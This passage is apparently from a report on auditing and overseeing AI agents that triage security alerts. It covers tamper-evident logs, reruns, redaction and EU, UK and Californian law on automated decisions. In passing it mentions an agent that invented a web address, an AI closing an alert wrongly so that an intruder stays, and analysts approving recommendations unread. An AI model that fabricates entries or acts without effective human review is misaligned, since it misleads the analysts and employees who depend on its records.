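Security Copilot, the wider product that includes the agent, sends its activity to Microsoft's audit tools only if an administrator agrees. One tool then receives administrative changes and a list of who did what and when, while another receives the text of prompts and responses. The audit log keeps entries for 180 days by default. Intruders sometimes go undetected for longer, so a SOC that wants to re-examine an old closure may need to extend the period. Microsoft's audit entries for its general Copilot assistants include the model's name, version and provider,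 and the files it consulted.

In an April notice, Microsoft (2026) listed a confidence score and a view of the reasoning as "in development" for an agent that triages possible data leaks. Microsoft said that without these features, analysts go back to reviewing alerts by hand, which defeats the purpose of the automation.

CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* advertises a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation for each detection, along with traces of what an agent did, audit logs and a history of agent versions. The sales page doesn't list the fields in those logs. A buyer should ask whether "agent version" covers the underlying language model or only the instructions and tools that the customer configured.

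### Changing one entry in a chain

After a breach, people may have a motive to alter the record. A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H( eᵢ , hᵢ₋₁ ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256 and start the chain from a fixed word.

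A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits as the new hash, starting from zero. The last column shows the hashes if somebody later lowers the AI's score from 90 to 60.

| Entry | Value | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score | 90, later changed to 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Minute the score arrived | 14 | 44 | 34 |
| Minute of the approval | 15 | 23 | 53 |

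If the culprit changes only the score, it no longer matches its stored hash of 90. If the culprit corrects that hash as well, the next hash no longer matches, and so on down the chain. In this toy example, the culprit could easily find a different set of entries that also ends in 23, but SHA-256 makes that practically impossible.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change and produce a consistent chain. The SOC can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. If that party holds the hash 23 and the log now ends in 53, the log has changed. If the SOC sends the hash every hour, a culprit has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

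An outside copy is also needed to reveal missing entries at the end. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but hashes alone can't confirm this for the most recent entries. If somebody deletes the approval from the example, the remaining hashes, 90 and 44, are still valid. Only a person who knows that the chain once ended in 23 can tell that an entry is missing.

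An intact hash chain doesn't prove that the record is complete, because an event that nobody logged leaves no trace in it. It also doesn't prove that the entries are true. If the university's agent had written its invented web address into a hash chain, or an analyst had entered a made-up reason, the chain would have preserved the false entry.

### Why a rerun can differ

An investigator who doubts an old verdict can easily read back the stored outputs. Running the case again is also an obvious check, but it is a new experiment and may give a different result even if nobody has tampered with anything.

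A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. Repeating the same random choices helps reproduce its output but may not be enough, since Alnasir notes that even a complete copy of the software doesn't guarantee identical calculations on the chips that run these models. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally that changes which word the model chooses.

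Small differences accumulate for an agent because each query depends on the last result. If an investigation has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of going the same way as before, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The model may also have changed. A vendor can replace it, and an agent that learns from feedback may have acquired new lessons since.

The data can also change after the decision. The VPN log may have expired, or an outside address that had a clean reputation in March may be on a blocklist by June. In the travelling employee's case, the first search covered 90 days and found the Lisbon address only on the night of the alert. A rerun the following week would probably also find logins from the rest of the trip, so the address would no longer look new and the score would probably be lower. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had miscalculated.

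To avoid this, the SOC can store the raw results and give them to the model again instead of repeating the searches. It must also restore the instructions and lessons from the same moment. Alnasir warns that restoring different parts of a system from different times can produce a run that works perfectly but no longer matches the original. Even then, if the model requests a search that nobody ran that night, there is no stored result to return.

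A different answer on a rerun therefore isn't evidence that the record is false. Several reruns with the right inputs can show how stable the verdict was. If the agent recommends disabling the account in 19 runs out of 20, the original recommendation was typical. If it does so in 11, the analyst acted on a recommendation that was close to a coin toss and couldn't have known this from the 90%.

### Storage and review costs

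Ojewale and colleagues say that adding their logging takes modest extra work and warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, but they don't measure the cost of storing or reviewing them. A rough calculation suggests that reviewing the records costs more than storing them.

If there are 3,000 alerts a day and each record takes 3 megabytes, enough for the text, the raw results and a few screenshots, the records take up 9 gigabytes a day, or about 1.6 terabytes over 180 days. That fits on one ordinary hard disk. Backups, fast searching and full copies of network traffic would need more space, in some cases much more.

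Suppose a person needs ten minutes to review one record. Reviewing the monthly sample of 300 closed alerts from the earlier example would take 50 hours. The 3,000 reviews needed to lower the limit on missed attacks to one in a thousand would take 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people.

If analysts spent 20 seconds typing a reason for each of the 3,000 alerts, it would take them almost 17 hours a day in total, and many of the reasons would probably be as uninformative as the ones in Moosmann's study. It makes more sense for software to fill in most fields and prompt analysts for a reason only when they overrule the AI or take an action that is hard to undo.

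### What a record gives away

The better a record explains a decision, the more it can reveal to someone who shouldn't have it. In the travelling employee's case, the entry "Not connected: travel bookings" saves the analyst time, but it would also show an attacker that the AI can't check travel bookings. Anyone who breaks into the SOC's records could learn which systems its AI can't access, which thresholds it uses and which kinds of alert it closes without human review.

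An explanation that reaches the wrong person can help an attacker without a break-in. Researchers have shown that explanations can help outsiders copy a model or work out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. For a SOC, the more immediate danger is a statement of what would have changed the verdict, such as "This transfer would not have raised an alert below 2 gigabytes." An intruder who reads it learns the limit immediately, instead of having to find it by trial and error and risk setting off an alarm with every attempt.

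Other explanations expose information about people or customers. A comparison with similar cases can reveal an incident at another customer. The employee's record shows where they were at a given hour and may also include a home address or phone number. Prompts can contain anything an analyst pasted into them.

Keeping this record also means monitoring the analysts. A log of what they opened, and for how many seconds, shows whether approval has become a formality, but a manager can use the same log to rank staff by speed. Ojewale and colleagues say that having logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. A practical reason to agree is that analysts who expect managers to count their clicks may open every attachment without reading it, and the log would then no longer show what they considered.

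### Layers and redactions

The usual answer is to let each reader see only part of the record. Security Copilot does a simple version of this by separating activity from text. A person with access only to the activity can see that an analyst asked the assistant something at 22:14, but not what the question was.

Microsoft requires people who view the triage agent's results to have at least the permissions that the agent has. CrowdStrike says that its assistant never shows users anything they couldn't otherwise see. Both rules stop people from using the AI to get around access controls. But under Microsoft's rule, each extra permission for the agent reduces the number of people who can check its work. An agent that can read all email may be better at finding phishing, but few people in a company should have that permission, so few could supervise the agent.

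The following arrangement is one possibility.

| Reader | Sees | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or colleague on the case | The full record of that case | Other customers' cases, so can't check a claim that this alert resembles one of them |
| Engineer | Many cases, with codes in place of names | Local knowledge, such as which accounts belong to people who travel |
| Security chief | Counts, times, approvals and corrections, with the full text on request | Any view of whether the evidence supported a verdict, until they ask for the text |
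| Customer of an outside SOC | Its own data, the verdicts, and whether a person closed each alert | Thresholds and detection rules, so can't judge whether they were sensible |
| Locked-out employee, after an identity check | The login and transfer in question, the action, whether a person approved it, and how to object | The score and the rule, so can't tell whether the software treats similar employees alike |

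Replacing names with codes works only if outsiders can't reverse the codes. A plain hash of an employee's name is a poor code, because anybody with a staff list can hash every name on it and look for a match. Even for a company with 150,000 employees, this takes a laptop less than a second.

Redaction also conflicts with the hash chain. If a SOC deletes a phone number from an old entry, that entry no longer matches its hash, as if somebody had tampered with it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging only hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. The SOC can then delete the fuller record and leave the chain intact. For short or predictable text such as a phone number, it should add a random string before hashing and delete that string along with the record. Otherwise someone could guess the number and confirm the guess by hashing it. After the deletion,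 a reader can still verify that an entry existed but cannot find out what it contained.

The same paper proposes signed pointers for use between organisations. A provider gives its customer a signed reference to a record, plus a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. If the provider later produces the full record in a dispute, the customer can check it against the hash. Until then, the customer knows that the record exists but not what it contains. The provider decides when to disclose it, unless a contract or the law requires otherwise.

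An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the full records of many cases can make up for some of the limits in the table on what customers and employees may read. The reviewer could check whether the software flags people who write in a second language more often than others, without revealing its thresholds. Employees would still have to trust the reviewer's findings. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging every export of any part of the record, which would include exports by the reviewer.

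## What can people demand by law or contract?

A company may want to tell a locked-out employee about the suspicious login but withhold the score. Whether it can legally do so depends on where the employee works and what the lockout led to. Statutes and court rulings bind the company. Official guidance shows how an authority reads the law or what it considers good practice, but nobody can sue over guidance alone. A company that buys a security service can also demand whatever its contract provides.

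### Two people turned down by a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the travelling employee demand the most. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these phrases in two rulings, both about credit scores.

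In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

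The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

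The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it supplied suggested she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

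### Does an analyst's approval take the case outside Article 22?

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have a significant effect. Disabling an account easily counts as a decision, since the CJEU interprets the term broadly enough to include a probability.

Analyst A's approval of the lockout may not be enough to escape the second condition. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

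Both sides in a dispute could cite Analyst A's record, because the analyst gave a sensible reason but approved the action within about a minute, without opening the attachments. A SOC whose analysts approve every recommendation this way would struggle to show that the analysts are making the decisions.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the employee could also argue that the 90% score was itself the decision. This argument is weaker for the employee than it was for the borrower, because when a company runs its own SOC, the same organisation produces the score and disables the account, so it can answer for both. An outside SOC is more like SCHUFA, but it normally handles the data on the company's instructions, and the company remains responsible to the employee. How far the ruling applies beyond credit agencies is unsettled.

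The court also defined influence more crudely than researchers do. It relied on how often a low score was followed by a refusal and did not consider what the bank would have done without the score. By that standard, a SOC that disables nearly every account scored at 90% draws strongly on the score, even if its analysts would have disabled most of those accounts anyway. That argument would be hard to make about the university SOC, where analysts often rejected the agent's recommendations.

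The employee's claim would most likely fail on the third condition. Under the authorities' guidelines, the effects should be serious or long-lasting, and the account was disabled from 22:15 to 08:40, mostly overnight. The answer could change if the lockout had cost the employee a shift's wages or led to a suspension.

If all three conditions are met, the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person complains. The company then needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person, or the person has explicitly consented. An employee's consent is a weak basis because it is hard to refuse an employer. The GDPR's preamble mentions the "security and reliability of a service" as a purpose for which a law might authorise automated decisions, but a company relying on that exception still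 needs such a law.

This matters most where software disables accounts automatically and an analyst reviews them later. The review can provide the human intervention that the GDPR requires as a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original lockout a human decision.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. Anyone relying on the article should check whether the new wording has become law.

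### What the explanation has to contain

An expert appointed by the Austrian court in the Dun & Bradstreet case thought the customer needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

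The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain which of the person's data the system used and how, in a way the person can understand, even if the system is complicated. For profiling like that in the case, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

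For the travelling employee, such an explanation might read: "Our software compared Tuesday's login with your account's logins over the past 90 days and checked how much data left the file server afterwards. The address was new and the transfer was large. The software would not have recommended disabling your account if you had logged in from an address you had used before." The last sentence must be true, so somebody has to check it by rerunning the case with an address the employee had used before.

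The words "actually applied" make a faithful explanation a legal requirement, so a justification that a language model writes afterwards may not be enough. A company that can't establish what its agent relied on may be unable to comply. But the standard is probably easier to meet than this suggests, because "procedure and principles" can be fairly general. A record of the systems the agent queried, the data it received and the rule that turned its verdict into an action would cover much of what the standard requires.

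Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, the employee still has the ordinary right of access to their personal data. In the Austrian case, the CJEU noted that the customer could use this right to obtain the credit profile itself. By the same reasoning, the employee can probably demand the login records and the 90% score. A SOC that shows the score to its analysts but not to the employee therefore needs a legal reason to withhold it.

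### Trade secrets and security secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A vendor's detection method could easily qualify. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold everything beyond what it had already told the customer. Austrian law supported that argument because it generally excluded access where a business secret was at risk.

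The CJEU ruled that a general exclusion of this kind is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure, but the person should not be refused all information.

A SOC's main worry is helping an intruder, not a competitor, and the ruling doesn't directly address that. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU countries restrict access rights by law for purposes such as preventing crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A company that refuses "for security reasons" should therefore be able to name the law it relies on.

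After checking the employee's identity, the company could disclose the login, the transfer and the kinds of data used, but withhold the transfer size that triggers an alert. If the employee complained, the authority could see that threshold and judge whether the company had good reason to withhold it. Deciding which details would help an intruder takes some work in each case, but few locked-out employees are likely to ask.

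### Britain and California

The UK had the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can make most such decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them give their views, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

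In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, says human reviewers should weigh each recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and be able to go against the recommendation. The guidance predates the new Act, but the idea of meaningful involvement hasn't changed much. Analyst A, who read only a summary, would do poorly by this standard, while Analyst B, who phoned the employee and found the hotel booking, would do well.

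An older guide by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute recommends explaining the reasons for an AI-assisted decision, who is responsible for it and which data it used. The guide also covers decisions that a person makes with AI help, but as guidance it creates no right to an explanation. UK data-protection law lets an organisation withhold information to the extent that disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. This could apply when a SOC suspects that the person asking is the intruder.

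California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements, which are to give notice beforehand, explain a decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

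The list of significant decisions includes hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal. It covers suspending an employee because of a security score, but not an overnight lockout. A business may omit from its notices and explanations anything that would compromise its ability to detect and investigate security incidents or resist fraud.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated significant decisions | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with notice, explanation and usually an opt-out |
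| What makes a person's involvement count | More than a token gesture, according to guidelines | "Meaningful" involvement, as the ICO interprets it | Three conditions written into the rules |
| Withholding details for security | Depends on national law, within limits | Allowed where disclosure would be likely to prejudice the fight against crime | Allowed where disclosure would compromise security |

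All three would examine what Analyst A did in that minute, and California would go about it most mechanically.

### Which security tools are high-risk?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The two Annex III headings relevant to SOCs are critical infrastructure and employment.

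The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret these categories, but they are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that a tool used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the infrastructure category, which covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

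| AI system | High-risk as critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks | No |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor load, stability or shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Surveillance of an electricity site's perimeter | Yes |
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Managing trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No |

The operator's government must also have formally designated it as a critical entity, so the same grid software can be high-risk at one company but not at another.

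The first two rows can be hard to separate at a power company. An attack on the grid's control system might appear first as strange load data, and a single product could monitor both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July, two months after the draft guidelines appeared. It bases a component's safety function on the provider's intended purpose, and a system also qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a security agent wrongly disables a control-room engineer's account during an emergency. The vendor would say the agent is purely for cybersecurity, but someone could argue that its malfunction endangered people. The Act's preamble supports the vendor's position because it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

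For ordinary SOC tools, the employment category is more likely to apply. Clifford Chance's *What does the EU AI Act mean for employers* (2024) notes that the list includes systems that monitor or evaluate workers. There is a good case that a tool that looks for intruders in employees' accounts falls outside this category, because it checks whether the person logging in is the employee. An insider-threat tool that scores employees on how likely they seem to steal data is much closer to evaluating their behaviour, as is software that uses the SOC's own records to rate its analysts.

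Such a tool may still be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can qualify if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Cuatrecasas, another law firm, points out that this exemption never covers systems that profile people.

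### Logs, oversight and the right to learn the AI's role

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, and its provider must supply instructions that explain its abilities and limits. The system must also allow effective human oversight. The people who oversee it should be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent people and tell workers before using such a system on them.

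That organisation must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Microsoft's audit log keeps entries for 180 days by default, which would be a few days too short.

Article 86 comes closest to giving people a right to know what the AI contributed. It entitles an affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so Analyst A's approval would not rule it out.

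But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems from the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A worker dismissed on the basis of an insider-threat score could probably use it, but the travelling employee probably couldn't, because the tool was meant to detect intruders and the lockout was short.

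It is less clear when that worker could first do so. Under the amended *Article 113* of the AI Act, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the list of exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The list doesn't mention Article 86, which suggests that the right has applied since that date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed to 2027, and until they apply, an employer could argue that no system is high-risk under Article 86.

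The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance weren't ready. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply later, from 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules exempt systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald notes, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A security agent may receive a new underlying model several times a year. If that counts as a significant design change, many tools could soon lose the exemption.

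Two duties already apply whether or not a tool is high-risk. Providers of AI that interacts directly with people must generally ensure that those people know it is AI, which would cover a chatbot that messages an employee to ask "Was this login you?" Organisations that use AI must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The EU regulation's text leaves a duty on these organisations, without requiring them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, and gives the Commission and national governments a supporting role. Cooley instead describes the July amendment as shifting the literacy duty to those bodies.

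### Do incident reports have to mention AI?

Regulators and investors usually learn about a security decision only after it has gone badly wrong. Four sets of rules determine what many organisations must report. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers important sectors, including outside SOCs. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers EU financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital elements, and US securities rules cover listed companies.

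| Rule | First deadline | What the report must explain |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within a month of the fuller 72-hour notification, severity, impact and likely root cause |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | In the final report, root causes and how the firm resolved them |
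| Cyber Resilience Act | Within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | The flaw or incident, its severity and the corrective measures |
| US securities rules | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Its nature, scope, timing and material impact |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is the newest. Prighter's *Transitional and Final Provisions* gives its starting date as 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies. The duty binds the vendor of a security product, not the company whose SOC uses it.

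None of the four specifically covers the part AI played in the response. The root cause comes closest, but even that may leave it out. If an AI wrongly closes an alert about a stolen password and the intruder stays for three months, the cause of the intrusion is the theft. The closure explains only why the intruder stayed so long. An honest account of the timeline should mention the closure, but a company could complete the form without saying whether software or a person closed the alert. US rules also require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. A company that relied heavily on AI might need to say so there to avoid misleading investors.

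Most of the deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of an incident, but the rules don't settle whether an AI's verdict counts as awareness. Suppose an agent reports a 95% chance of a serious breach at 22:14 on Friday, and nobody reads the report until 08:40 on Monday. If the agent's verdict started the clock, the 24-hour warning was due on Saturday evening. If only a person can be aware, the organisation has until Tuesday morning, and it benefits from leaving its alerts unread. A regulator would probably object to the second reading, and would first look for the times when the agent produced its report and an analyst opened it.

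### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't require a private SOC to explain anything, but buyers and regulators often borrow its terms. In 2021 it published four principles of explainable AI:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its output.
- Meaningful: the intended reader can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
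- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

The third principle is that an explanation should be faithful to what the system did, which NIST treats separately from whether the output is right. NIST also accepts that the second and third principles can conflict, because an explanation short enough for an analyst to use will leave out some of what the system did. The fourth principle supports telling the analyst that the tool can't see travel bookings.

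The principles don't ask what the analyst did with the explanation. A tool could satisfy all four while its users approved every recommendation unread.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC can use the part on defence as a checklist when deciding what to delegate and how to supervise it. Both the profile and the framework are voluntary, but a contract can make either binding by requiring the provider to follow it.

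### Terms for buyers and insurers

A company that owes its employee an explanation may lack the necessary information because its security vendor holds it. This problem worried the judges in the SCHUFA case, and a company that buys its security from a vendor has to require the vendor by contract to provide that information.

Some contract terms are compulsory. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles personal data on a company's behalf must agree to supply the information needed to show that it complies, and to allow audits. DORA requires financial firms' technology contracts to oblige the provider to help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm and its regulator inspect and audit the provider. Under the amended AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must specify in writing what information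 and technical access the provider will get. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose AI models. According to McCann FitzGerald, a designated operator of critical infrastructure can also use its procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing its designation.

The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI contain the most useful ready-made wording for requiring an explanation of a single decision. They oblige the supplier to help explain how the system reached a particular result, including the main factors and the changes to the input that would have produced a different result. To do this honestly, the supplier must rerun the case with altered evidence. The clauses are voluntary, and private companies can copy them too.

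Under US government guidance on buying AI, issued in April 2025, federal agencies are to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product they already use. A SOC could similarly require notice before a vendor replaces the model behind its triage agent, so that the SOC can test the new model on old cases.

None of these texts was written for alert triage, so a SOC's customer has to add its own terms. It could ask for a monthly count of alerts closed without human review, the results of blind checks on a sample of them, and the full decision record for any alert that preceded a breach. It should also agree with the provider on how long those records are kept and in what format they are handed over when the contract ends. A small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, but it can still ask for the monthly count before signing.

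Cyber insurers commonly ask on their application forms about controls such as multi-factor authentication and round-the-clock monitoring, and a customer that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to void a policy because a customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to give up the policy. If an insurer asks whether analysts review alerts around the clock, and an AI closes half of them without human review, answering "yes" without explanation is risky. The company should describe the arrangement and keep a copy of what it told the insurer.
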